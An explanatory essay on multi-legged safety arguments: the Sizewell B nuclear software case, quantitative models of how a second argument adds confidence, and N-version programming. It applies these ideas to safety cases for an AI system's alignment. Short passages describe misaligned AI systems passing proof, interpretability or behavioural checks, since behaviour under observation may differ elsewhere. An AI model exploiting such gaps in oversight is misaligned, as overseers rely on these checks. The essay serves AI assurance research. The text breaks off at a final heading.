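# Combining proof, interpretability and behavioural evidence in the case that an AI system is aligned

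## How nuclear software assessors came to ask for more than one argument

A multi-legged argument supports one claim by two or more different routes, in the hope that if one is mistaken, another will still support the claim. The idea comes from safety engineering. British nuclear inspectors took it up around 1990, when the builder of a new power station wanted a computer to shut the reactor down in an emergency and no single method could show that the software was reliable enough. To judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system's goals are acceptable, an assessor can similarly draw on mathematical proof, examination of the system's internals, and its behaviour in tests and in use. Each has gaps, so it is natural to try them together.

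Arguments of this kind are usually part of a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a regulator or a board uses it to decide whether to go ahead. The reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument. The case has to show that the outcome is acceptable, so a list of good practices that the developer followed is not enough. According to Buhl and colleagues, the practice developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older habit of checking products against fixed design rules. Critics think that a safety case can give false assurance,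 because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review.

### The protection system at Sizewell B

Sizewell B is a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk. Its Primary Protection System, the first in the UK to depend on software, monitors the reactor and intervenes when readings go out of bounds. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* lists neutron flux at several ranges, power density in the core and control rod positions among the quantities monitored. Each action needs votes from at least two of four separate channels, which the engineers call guardlines. The system can then drop the control rods into the core, trip the turbines and start cooling.

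A Secondary Protection System, which is wired directly and contains no computer, backs up the primary one. The minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989).

Protection systems rarely have to act, so engineers measure their reliability per emergency rather than per hour. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that a protection system fails when it is needed. If a plant needed protection once a year, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would mean one unprotected emergency in ten thousand years, on average. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) gives a stricter target for Sizewell B, a pfd of 10⁻⁷ for its two protection systems together, with 10⁻⁴ to come from the computer and 10⁻³ from the hardwired system. Multiplying those two figures gives the combined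 pfd only if the systems fail independently.

### Why neither testing nor good design could carry the claim

An obvious way to establish a pfd of 10⁻⁴ is to simulate emergencies and count failures. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s current guide for its inspectors, showing 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. A system whose true pfd was exactly 10⁻⁴ would pass that many tests about one time in a hundred. This calculation holds only if the simulated emergencies resemble the ones the plant will meet and the testers can recognise a wrong response.

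The regulator of the day held that no test programme had yet proved good enough to give a definitive figure for software reliability, and that analysing the design could not predict the figure either. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reported this position for a study group of the government's nuclear safety advisers. Part of the trouble is that software is discontinuous. A program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one, so engineers can't reason about it as they would about a beam, which will hold nine tonnes if it holds ten.

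Good design and careful production give reasons to expect few faults, but they do not provide a probability. Littlewood notes that even in safety-critical industries, one fault per thousand lines of code is considered first class. In an open letter to the regulator, reported by The Independent, the British Computer Society complained that the Sizewell program ran to 100,000 lines. At that rate, it would contain about a hundred faults. A program can have many faults and still work very well if they are obscure enough. In an old study of large IBM systems, which Littlewood cites, more than 60% of the faults were so obscure that each appeared only once in 5,000 years of use. But an assessor cannot tell from the quality of the production process whether a particular program's faults are this harmless, and a team's earlier successes do not guarantee its next product.

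### The special case procedure

The regulator, then the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, judged each safety case against a published set of Safety Assessment Principles. These included a Special Case Procedure for important equipment that could not be shown to be sound in the usual ways because of its technology. The operator then had to make its case on another basis, usually a "multi-legged" one that combined more than one argument. The inspectorate adapted this procedure for software. Two of its inspectors, D. M. Hunns and N. Wainwright, described the regulator's approach to Sizewell B in *Nuclear Engineering International* in September 1991. A year later, in the conference paper *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992), they explained how the inspectorate was applying the procedure to the primary system.

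The first leg concerned how the supplier had made the software. Littlewood and colleagues list what the inspectorate typically wanted to see:

- use of accepted international standards, such as IEC 880 for nuclear software;
- a quality assurance programme;
- a correct requirements specification, with every design feature traceable to a requirement;
- verification and validation by people independent of the designers;
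- a full set of commissioning tests with the system installed in the plant;
- sound arrangements for later changes to software and hardware.

The second leg was an independent examination of the finished product. Here the inspectorate expected manual and tool-assisted analysis of the code, a review of test coverage, checks on the software tools, and dynamic tests of the complete system with input signals that varied as they might in real operation. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe plans to run such tests on a representative set of equipment in the second half of 1992, using a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

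In October 1991, while the work was still going on, the minister David Heathcoat-Amory told Parliament that the inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable case, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*.

Even with both legs of Nuclear Electric's argument, the regulators were not confident enough in 10⁻⁴ for the software, according to Littlewood, though they were prepared to accept 10⁻³. Assessors made up the difference when they concluded that the other, hardwired system was ten times better than they had thought and could be credited with 10⁻⁴, and the station got its licence. By 2007 nobody had reported a software failure in operation. That is reassuring, but real demands on a protection system are rare, and a clean record over a few of them is not enough to distinguish a pfd of 10⁻³ from one of 10⁻⁴.

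The procedure is still in use, although the inspectorate no longer exists. An earlier edition of the guide, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), cites the 1991 and 1992 papers on Sizewell B as a source for its two legs. Both editions call the first leg *production excellence* and the second *independent confidence building*. The 2023 edition says that a team independent of the supplier should carry out the second leg on the finally delivered product, if possible using different methods from the supplier's. If the first leg has weaknesses, the operator has to compensate for them with extra work, and may not simply count that work again as part of the second leg. The guide also says that 10⁻⁴ is the lowest pfd anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. The 1998 study group used the same limit.

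Recent projects illustrate the procedure. In 2022 inspectors visited the Hinkley Point C team to check whether Funbase, the software tool it was using to develop the protection system, met the standard for production excellence (ONR, 2022). For the UK EPR reactor design, ONR lists statistical testing, static analysis and compiler validation as independent confidence building. According to ONR, the team behind another design, the UK HPR1000, found significant shortfalls in the production excellence of its own control platform and planned work to address them. In slides for practitioners, EDF Energy (2024) lists options for the second leg, including static code analysis, black-box testing, certification and supplier pedigree. Pedigree seems to be more evidence about the maker than a fresh examination of the product, so how separate the legs are will depend largely on which options the operator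 chooses.

### The parts of an argument

The procedure came out of practice, and for years it had no theory behind it. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood, who had both sat on the 1998 study group, tried to start developing one. They began by breaking an argument into its parts.

The *claim* is the statement that the whole argument must support, for example that the pfd of the protection software is below 10⁻³. A *leg* is one argument for the claim. It consists of *evidence* (what the assessors observed or derived), *assumptions* (what they take to be true without having shown it), and the reasoning that connects both to the claim.

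Bloomfield and Littlewood give a testing leg and a proof leg as examples. In the testing leg, the evidence is 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. The assumptions are that the tests represent the demands of real operation and that the demands are statistically independent. If both hold, the evidence supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. In the proof leg, the evidence is a mathematical verification that the program implements its formal specification, and the assumption is that the specification correctly captures what the engineers wanted. If that holds, the software has no faults, so its pfd is certain to be below 10⁻³.

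*Confidence* is the assessor's probability that the claim is true, and *doubt* is one minus that probability. Confidence is easy to confuse with the pfd, which is also a probability but describes the machine rather than the assessor's belief about it. The same evidence supports many pairs of pfd and confidence. In Littlewood's example, about 4,600 failure-free tests support a pfd of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence, 0.5 × 10⁻³ with 90%, and 0.15 × 10⁻³ with 50%. He suspects that the Sizewell regulators informally reasoned this way, and that they had some confidence in 10⁻⁴ but not enough, so they fell back on 10⁻³ and then treated it as true. He asks what happened to the remaining doubt, without accusing the regulators of incompetence.

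A leg can fail because there is too little evidence or because an assumption is false. More evidence of the same kind fixes only the first problem. Even a million tests will not help if the simulated emergencies do not resemble real ones. This is the main reason to want a second leg, which should rest on different assumptions. How much confidence it adds depends on how likely both legs' assumptions are to be false together.

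### Four ways to build two legs

Bloomfield and Littlewood found four rather different things in practice under the name of a two-legged argument.

| Form | First leg | Second leg |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with testing | Logical proof that the software is free of some class of faults | Statistical evidence for a particular pfd |
| Process with product | Indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process | Direct evaluation of the built system |
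| Complex with simple | A primary argument with extensive evidence | A simpler argument that makes up for serious weaknesses in the primary one |
| Separate teams | One team's analysis of the evidence | Another team's analysis of the same evidence, without contact between them |

Their example of proof with testing is Def Stan 00-55, the British defence ministry's standard for safety-critical software, which was still in development when Spicer spoke in 1989. Only the testing leg directly addresses the numerical claim. If testing gives 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁴, a proof might raise that confidence further. A single relevant failure in testing would refute the proof leg's conclusion that there are no faults.

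Sizewell B is the example of combining a leg about the production process with a leg about the finished product. Here too, one leg can undermine the other. ONR tells its inspectors that if independent checks find a significant number of faults, the operator must correct them and also go back through the production process to see whether similar errors have arisen elsewhere. The example of combining a complex leg with a simple one comes from a Civil Aviation Authority document on air traffic safety.

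Separate teams are the unusual case because both legs of the argument use the same evidence to support the same claim, and only the people differ. This can catch an analyst's mistake, but it can do nothing about a gap in the shared evidence.

These forms mostly lack any account of how much they achieve. Littlewood notes that a related defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, suggests a diverse two-legged argument to increase confidence but gives no guidance on how large the increase is. Varied viewpoints also do not always prevent overconfidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood recall a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world checked one another's work throughout but still claimed more accuracy than their measurements had.

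### Legs, chains and layers

A multi-legged argument is easy to confuse with a chain of reasoning, in which every step must hold. The proof leg above is itself a chain: the requirements must be right, the specification must capture them, the program must implement the specification, and the compiler must translate the program faithfully. If an assessor gives each of these four steps an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 66%. A second leg is supposed to support the claim even if the first leg fails, whereas another step in a chain adds another way for the chain to fail. A safety case that cites a lot of evidence may still be one long chain.

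Legs also differ from *layers* of protection. The hardwired system at Sizewell B is a layer, because it can still shut the reactor down if the computer fails in an emergency. A second leg in the safety case is another argument, meant to protect the regulator's judgement about the software. If the regulator wrongly accepts the software and it then fails, that argument cannot shut the reactor down.

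ONR expects two sound legs for a computer-based safety system. Where the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of them is computer-based, it also expects another to work without a computer. Layers can also partly make up for a weak judgement. In its letter, the British Computer Society suggested upgrading the hardwired system because its task force thought the software was too long and complex to be completely reliable. The Sizewell licence eventually rested on a similar trade-off, with less credit given to the software and more to the layer behind it. But the credit given to a layer is also a judgement, and someone had to argue that the hardwired system deserved 10⁻⁴.

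### From failure probabilities to goals

Developers and governments have recently become interested in safety cases for the most capable AI systems. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a case for a current system could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. Once a system is able to, the developer has to argue either that effective layers of safeguards are in place or that the system will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. The second argument requires a judgement about what the system is disposed to do. A *verdict of alignment* is the conclusion that a system has no goals that would lead it to act seriously against what its overseers intend.

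Three kinds of evidence might support that verdict. Mathematical proof derives a property of the system, or of the procedure that trained it, from a formal description and stated premises. Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations and what they represent. Behavioural evidence is what a system outputs and does, including its written reasoning, in tests or in ordinary use.

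Proof, interpretability and behavioural evidence differ in an important way from the legs of the Sizewell case, so combining them may not bring the same benefit. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, either leg would support the numerical claim if its assumptions were true. The proof would establish the probability of failure on demand (pfd) with certainty, and the tests would establish it with 99% confidence. They admit that such examples are somewhat special, and the regulator's actual procedure is looser. Excellent production never established a pfd by itself, and ONR states that a stronger first leg may reduce what it asks of the second, "but both legs need to be sound". Even so, all the evidence in the nuclear case concerns the subject of the claim, which is whether the software responds correctly when the reactor needs it.

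A proof directly shows that a formally defined property holds. Interpretability shows that certain structures are present in the network, or that a search did not find them. A test shows what the system did while it was being observed. None of these is a finding about goals, so each leg of the argument needs a *linking assumption*, which is whatever must be true for the leg's finding to support the claim about goals. For proof, the assumption is that the formal property excludes the goals the overseers are worried about. For interpretability, it is that a dangerous goal would show up in the structures the method can detect. For behaviour, it is that what the system did under observation is a good guide to what it would do elsewhere, including in situations nobody thought to try.

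The nuclear assessors made a similar assumption, that a formal specification captures the engineers' real requirements. They could at least check it against the tests, because a protection system that meets a bad specification will sooner or later respond wrongly to some simulated emergency, and an engineer can say what the right response would have been. There is no agreed reading of an AI system's goals to compare against, so a leg of the argument can produce a *false pass*, a favourable result when the system is in fact misaligned. This can happen even when the proof is valid, the measurements are accurate and the tests are honestly run, because the system may have a goal that lies outside what each of them examined.

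## How much confidence a second argument adds

Bloomfield and Littlewood set out to calculate how much doubt a second argument removes. Their examples concern protection software, but the calculation needs only a claim, some favourable results and an assessor's probabilities for the assumptions, so it would work the same way for a claim about an AI system's goals.

### Doubt after one leg

Suppose an argument based on testing claims that the software's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻³, and the software passes every test. Some doubt remains because the software may have passed by luck and the argument's assumptions may be false.

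Let *a* be the doubt that would remain if the assumptions were certainly true, and let *p* be the probability that they are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood assume the worst about a false assumption, which is that the claim is then false too. This gives

doubt ≤ *a*(1 − *p*) + *p*

With 4,603 clean tests, *a* is 1%. If the assessor is 99% sure of the assumptions, *p* is also 1%, and the doubt comes to about 2%, about twice what it would be if the assumptions were certain.

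More tests reduce *a* but not *p*. In most of their examples, Bloomfield and Littlewood set both at 10%, which gives a doubt of 19% and a confidence of 81%. If the testers ran enough tests to bring *a* down to 0.1%, the doubt would still be slightly more than 10%, and no amount of testing could raise this assessor's confidence above 90%.

Many things can make *p* larger than it looks. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, list incomplete or invalid data, a statistical model that does not fit, mistakes in the software that implements the model, and doubts about how the analyst has applied it. The calculated confidence level does not account for any of these.

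The proof leg has no *a*, because its claim is certain if the specification is right. If there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong, confidence in the claim is therefore 90%. Bloomfield and Littlewood don't model mistakes in the reasoning itself, but they think a simple extension could handle them.

### Adding proof to testing

An assessor who has both legs faces four possibilities. This is how they work out if each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of being false and the two are independent:

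| Testing assumptions | Proof assumption | Probability | Doubt in that case | Contribution to total doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 81% | None | 0 |
| False | True | 9% | None | 0 |
| True | False | 9% | 10% | 0.9% |
| False | False | 1% | 100% | 1% |

The total doubt is 1.9%, so confidence is 98.1%, compared with 81% from testing alone and 90% from proof alone. Testing alone could reach only 90% even if its assumptions were certain.

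More than half of the remaining doubt comes from the 1% chance that both sets of assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate only the independent case for this example, although they think independence is unlikely in practice. Suppose instead that the chance of both being false is 5%. The proof's assumption is then false on its own in the other 5% of cases, where testing still leaves 10% doubt. Their formula then gives a total doubt of 0.5% plus 5%, or 5.5%, so confidence drops to 94.5%.

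If there is a 10% chance both that the specification is wrong and that the tests are unrepresentative, confidence is 90%, the same as with the proof alone. In this case, the specification is wrong only when the tests are also unrepresentative, so testing never catches the error. The figures for each argument alone are the same in every case, so an assessor who knew only those figures could not tell whether testing had removed four fifths of the doubt left by the proof or none of it.

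Two testing legs together give less confidence. With the same 10% figures and independent assumptions, confidence rises from 81% to only 89.1%. This is partly because neither leg can give certainty, and partly because Bloomfield and Littlewood assume that two sound testing legs give no more confidence than one. Confidence is 97.2% if they instead assume that two sound legs make the claim certain, which they call perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

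### How cautious these figures are

Bloomfield and Littlewood's other conventions are also conservative. They treat the claim as certainly false when every leg's assumptions are false, although badly specified and badly tested software might still work. When only the proof's assumption is false, they give the assessor the confidence that testing alone would provide. The figures of 81%, 90% and 98.1% are therefore minimum levels of confidence.

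A cautious estimate of overall confidence can overstate how much the second leg adds. Suppose the claim has an even chance of being true when no leg's assumptions hold. Proof alone would then give 95% confidence and both legs 98.6%, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. Under Bloomfield and Littlewood's convention the gain is 8.1 points, because they start from a lower figure for the proof.

They also make the incautious simplification that the assessor's probability for each assumption stays the same after the evidence comes in. So even a long run of clean tests never leads the assessor to question whether the tests could detect a failure. Littlewood later dropped this simplification in work with David Wright, with some odd results.

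Even 98.1% confidence may not be enough for the assessor's decision. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright consider an expert who states only that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below some value *y*, with doubt *x*. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the system has a pfd of exactly *y* if the expert is right and fails every time if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then *x* + *y* − *xy*. For a pfd of 10⁻³ and a doubt of 1.9%, that is about 2%, or twenty times the claimed bound.

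This gives one answer to Littlewood's question about what happened to the remaining doubt at Sizewell B. The doubt an assessor ignores may be far larger than the failure probability under discussion. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the common remedy of arguing for a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ when the plant needs only 10⁻³. In their worst-case calculation, this works if the expert is 99.91% confident in 10⁻⁴. If the plant needs 10⁻⁵, the expert must be more than 99.999% confident, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever claim such confidence or be believed if they did.

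They also asked twelve experts from several European countries to judge a safety system. Three were very doubtful and gave it a high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) was below 10⁻², but their judgements implied an average pfd of about 10⁻². Most of them expected the system to be better than that, but the small chance that it was much worse raised the average.

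### Why one failed test refutes the proof

All these calculations assume that both legs succeed. A test failure does not weaken the two legs equally. The claim from testing is statistical, and a system with a pfd below 10⁻³ will fail occasionally. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, one failure alongside 6,635 successful demands still supports a pfd below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. That is about two thousand more demands than testers would need with no failures.

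The proof leg has no such margin. If the failure came from a kind of fault the proof ruled out, the leg's claim is false and confidence in it drops to zero, however carefully the mathematicians checked the proof. Either they made a mistake, or the program meets a specification that does not describe what the engineers wanted.

The assessor is then left with only the testing leg. In the mixed example, confidence would drop from 98.1% to below 81% unless the testers ran more demands. Engineers will presumably correct the fault. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest that the old proof, together with evidence that the correction worked, might then support some confidence that no faults of that kind remain, but they do not try to calculate how much.

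A regulator may not accept such a repair anyway. Littlewood and Wright (2007) write in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* that a failure in the final tests would be unacceptable in the British nuclear industry, even if the statistics allowed it.

Formal analysis can also reveal weaknesses in testing. *What Use is Verified Software?* (Rushby, 2007) mentions that static analysis, which examines a program without running it, found bugs in aircraft software that had already passed the tests and reviews required for the highest level of certification. Rushby thinks this is because formal methods cover every possible execution, including those that the developer and the tester both overlooked. If such a method finds errors that testing missed, the testing was not thorough enough and should be re-examined. Finding a fault doesn't refute a claim about the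 pfd the way a failed test refutes a claim of perfection, because the fault may hardly ever cause a failure. But it does give the assessor a reason to raise *p* for the testing leg.

### A network that links the two legs

Littlewood and Wright wanted to let the evidence change the assessor's view of the assumptions. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend directly on which. The assessor supplies probabilities for each quantity, given the ones that point to it. When some quantities become known, Bayes' theorem gives updated probabilities for the rest.

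Their network has six quantities:

- the true pfd of the system;
- whether the specification is correct;
- whether the test oracle is correct (the oracle is whatever the testers use to decide if a response was right);
- the result of verifying the program against the specification;
- the result of the tests;
- the decision to accept or reject the claim.

Only the verification result and the test result can be observed directly, and they determine the decision. The verification result depends on the system's true probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the specification. The test result depends on the true pfd and the oracle, which is used to judge the system's responses. The specification also affects the true pfd, because a system built to a good specification is more likely to be reliable. It affects the oracle too, because people who misunderstood what the system should do when they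 wrote the specification may make the same mistake when they judge its responses.

The verification leg checks the program against a specification, and the testing leg checks its behaviour against an oracle. Littlewood and Wright assume that testers with a correct oracle notice every failure. They treat verification against a correct specification as fairly reliable, with a small chance that a perfect program fails or an imperfect one passes. They are deliberately pessimistic in assuming that any program passes verification against an incorrect specification and that an incorrect oracle never reveals a failure. They also assume that the simulated emergencies perfectly represent real ones, which they admit is unrealistic.

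Twelve numbers describe an assessor's beliefs in this network. In one example, verification never makes an error when the specification is correct, and the assessor is 80% sure that it is correct. If the oracle would always be correct when the specification is wrong, the doubt left after both legs succeed is 0.00022. If the oracle would always be wrong when the specification is wrong, the doubt is 0.098, more than four hundred times as much. Bloomfield and Littlewood's model shows the same effect, since the benefit there depends on how often both assumptions are false.

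In another example, verification errs 10% of the time in each direction, and the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being incorrect. Proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12. Littlewood and Wright report the doubt for a 10% chance that both yardsticks are wrong and plot a curve for other values. The other rows of this table come from their formula:

| Chance that both yardsticks are wrong | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after testing and proof |
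|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| 10% | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 14% | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 20% (always wrong together) | 0.088 | 0.104 |

If the yardsticks are independent, a successful proof halves the doubt that remains after testing. At 14% dependence, the proof leaves that doubt unchanged, and above 14% it increases it. In the simpler model, a successful proof could not increase doubt.

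### Their favourable case

In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045, a reduction of almost two thirds. The verification is better in this example. If the specification is correct, it rejects 1% of perfect programs and passes 4% of imperfect ones.

The paper's example favours a second argument more than its description suggests. The paper describes the specification and the oracle as positively associated, so that if one is wrong the other is more likely to be wrong too, but the printed probabilities have the opposite association. The specification has a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle 50%, so both would be wrong 17.5% of the time if they were independent, but the printed figure is 10%. The paper's formula gives 0.045 for the printed probabilities, about 0.07 if the two are independent, and about 0.09 if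 they are as strongly associated as the text suggests. A second argument still helps in all three cases, but the reduction of two thirds depends on the oracle being less likely to be wrong when the specification is wrong.

More recent methods also rely on the analyst to judge how dependent the evidence is before combining it, since their calculations cannot determine this. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, in which an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The analyst accumulates opinions if the evidence behind them is independent and averages them if it is dependent. Averaging two equally confident opinions leaves confidence unchanged, as does complete overlap in Bloomfield and Littlewood's model of two similar legs. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield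 and Rushby, 2026) likewise offers different calculations for different degrees of independence among the parts of an argument.

### When a second success lowers confidence

The strangest of Littlewood and Wright's results concerns an assessor who gains confidence from a proof alone and from testing alone, but has less confidence after both than after testing. The claim is again that the pfd is below 10⁻³, and the testing leg consists of 10,006 demands without a failure. The probabilities that the specification is wrong come from the same example:

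| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Probability that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 | 0.034% |
| Successful proof | 0.9659 | 3.9% |
| Successful testing | 0.999627 | 0.042% |
| Both | 0.9671 | 3.7% |

Adding the proof to the tests raises the doubt from less than 0.04% to more than 3%, because this assessor did not expect the proof to succeed. Even with a correct specification, they gave the software less than a 1% chance of being perfect, and they believed that an imperfect program would almost never pass verification. So if the specification is correct, the probability of a successful proof is only about 0.85% before any testing. If the specification is wrong, Littlewood and Wright assume that the proof is certain to succeed. Success is then over a hundred times more likely with a wrong specification than with a correct one, which makes a wrong specification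 a serious possibility even though the assessor had almost dismissed it.

Without the tests, the proof would still raise the assessor's confidence overall. The assessor began with a 20% doubt about the system, mostly because a correctly specified system might still be unreliable, and a successful proof nearly rules that out. But 10,006 clean tests have already ruled it out, so after testing the proof can add very little confidence. It still makes the assessor more suspicious of the specification. The assessor also believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, in which case the clean tests provide no reassurance.

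Littlewood and Wright's own explanation gives the tests a larger role, saying that they make the assessor slightly more suspicious of the oracle and therefore of the specification. But in their numbers, testing raises the probability of a wrong specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%, and the proof then raises it to 3.7%.

They found this example with a numerical search, and they doubt that an expert would hold some of the beliefs it assumes. The assessor begins almost certain that the specification is correct. The assumed spread of pfds gives a lot of weight to systems that fail nearly every time. The pessimistic rule that a wrong specification lets every system pass makes a successful proof more suspicious than it would otherwise be.

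A proof can lower confidence even without these extremes. In the example where the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, a proof starts to lower confidence once the chance that both are wrong passes 14%. At that threshold, the oracle is wrong about 70% of the time when the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright suggest that associations this strong may be implausible, but 70% does not seem absurd if the same people wrote both from the same understanding of the plant.

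Another of Littlewood and Wright's examples has the same reversal. Confidence starts at 0.591, and testing alone raises it to 0.708, but testing and proof together raise it only to 0.670. The assessor is only about 57% sure that the specification is correct. The example is extreme in that the assessor also believes a wrong specification practically guarantees a wrong oracle. Littlewood and Wright use it for a different purpose, to show how little testing can add to a proof, since 19,921 clean tests leave the confidence from the proof almost unchanged.

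They could not find a case where adding successful tests to a successful proof lowered confidence in the claim about the probability of failure on demand (pfd), and they conjecture that their model does not allow one. They take no position on whether a proof would ever lower a real expert's confidence in this way. They say their results concern what might happen, and they ask how far the cautious assumptions are responsible. They had not expected these results when they built the network, and they think a more realistic model would probably surprise people more often.

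The effect is not specific to nuclear software. A success is evidence that the yardstick is bad if a bad yardstick would pass nearly everything and a good one would pass very little. Someone assessing an AI system's goals would be in this position if they thought that few such systems were aligned and that a flawed examination would pass nearly all of them.

### Claims of perfection and claims about less

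Some of these surprises disappear if the claim is that the system is perfect, meaning that its probability of failure on demand is exactly zero. A perfect system never fails a test, so in Littlewood and Wright's model a test run without failures can only make perfection more likely, whether or not the assessor already has a proof. Rushby concludes that the surprising outcomes disappear when verification supports an unconditional claim, and he sees this as a real advantage of formal proof.

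Littlewood and Wright's result covers only adding tests to a proof, whereas the reversal came from adding a proof to tests. Their reasoning would also apply to adding a proof if verification never rejected a perfect program, but they allow for such mistakes and do not claim the result.

Rushby points out a more practical limit. The network is built on the assumption that the proof covers the full specification, but engineers often prove much less, for example that a program will never divide by zero. Evidence that the program meets the full specification may not support this narrower property, even if the property is part of the specification. Rushby illustrates this with a playing card. Learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, which is red, but doesn't make it more likely to be red. An assessor with a proof of one property and test results about another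 therefore has to work out how the two properties are related before adding up the support.

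## What it means for arguments to fail independently

In Bloomfield and Littlewood's calculation, as in Littlewood and Wright's network, the value of a second leg depends on how often both legs go wrong together. For a claim about an AI system's goals, the dangerous error is a false pass. Two legs *fail independently* if, among misaligned systems, a false pass by one makes a false pass by the other no more likely:

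P(both pass | misaligned) ≤ P(first passes | misaligned) × P(second passes | misaligned)

Suppose each leg passes 10% of misaligned systems. If the legs fail independently, the second passes at most 10% of the misaligned systems that the first passed, so at most 1% of all misaligned systems pass both. Statistical independence requires exactly 1%, but an assessor has no reason to object to a lower figure. A third leg must likewise pass at most 10% of the misaligned systems that passed the first two, and checking the legs in pairs does not establish that it does.

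### Why agreement proves little

The definition leaves out aligned systems because any two good legs will both pass them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are misaligned, and each of two legs passes all 900 aligned systems and 10 of the misaligned ones.

| Outcome | Legs fail independently | Legs always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass an aligned system | 900 | 900 |
| Both pass a misaligned system | 1 | 10 |
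| Both reject a misaligned system | 81 | 90 |
| The legs disagree | 18 | 0 |

Even the independent legs give the same verdict on 98% of the systems. A pass from one raises the chance of a pass from the other from 91% to 99%, only because both verdicts depend on whether the system is aligned. An assessor therefore can't tell from frequent agreement alone whether the legs tend to make the same mistakes. To find out, the assessor would have to know which systems are misaligned.

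Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest a different definition, in which two arguments are independent if their doubts multiply. Two arguments that each give 90% confidence would then give 99% together. But an assessor's confidence after seeing an argument includes whatever confidence they had before it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident will still be 90% confident after seeing an argument that would pass any system. Multiplying the doubts from two such arguments would give 99% confidence, although neither provided any evidence.

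### Different methods, evidence, assumptions and people

Legs can differ in their methods, their evidence, their assumptions or the people who carry them out, and legs that differ in one respect may be the same in another. Suppose one team tests a reactor's protection software in simulated emergencies, while another team proves that the code meets a formal specification. The methods, evidence and people are different, but both teams worked from the plant designers' list of possible emergencies, which omits one kind of pipe break. Neither the simulations nor the specification covers that break, so both legs count in favour of software that would do nothing if the pipe broke.

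A single team doing both jobs might have caught the omission if it had taken the emergencies for its tests from accident records instead of the designers' list. Independence depends mostly on whether the same false assumption can undermine both legs. Using different people helps to the extent that they're less likely to take the same things for granted.

Even assumptions about different subjects may be false together. Bloomfield and Littlewood give the example of assessors who discover that their tests did not represent real operation. The assessors might conclude that they don't understand the system very well, and start to doubt the formal specification too.

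### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers had already tried to make programs fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams separately write a program for the same task, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million. The technique was expensive, so it was mostly used in safety-critical systems, but language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to experiment with it again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

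*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of independence. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each got a different set, because using the same tests for every program might have filtered out shared faults.

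They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, the "gold" version, which had passed several million test cases in an earlier study. Some earlier experimenters had accepted an answer as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not have noticed when both versions made the same mistake.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

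About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry rather than on the specification. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so separating the programmers geographically had not prevented them.

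### The dispute over the experiment

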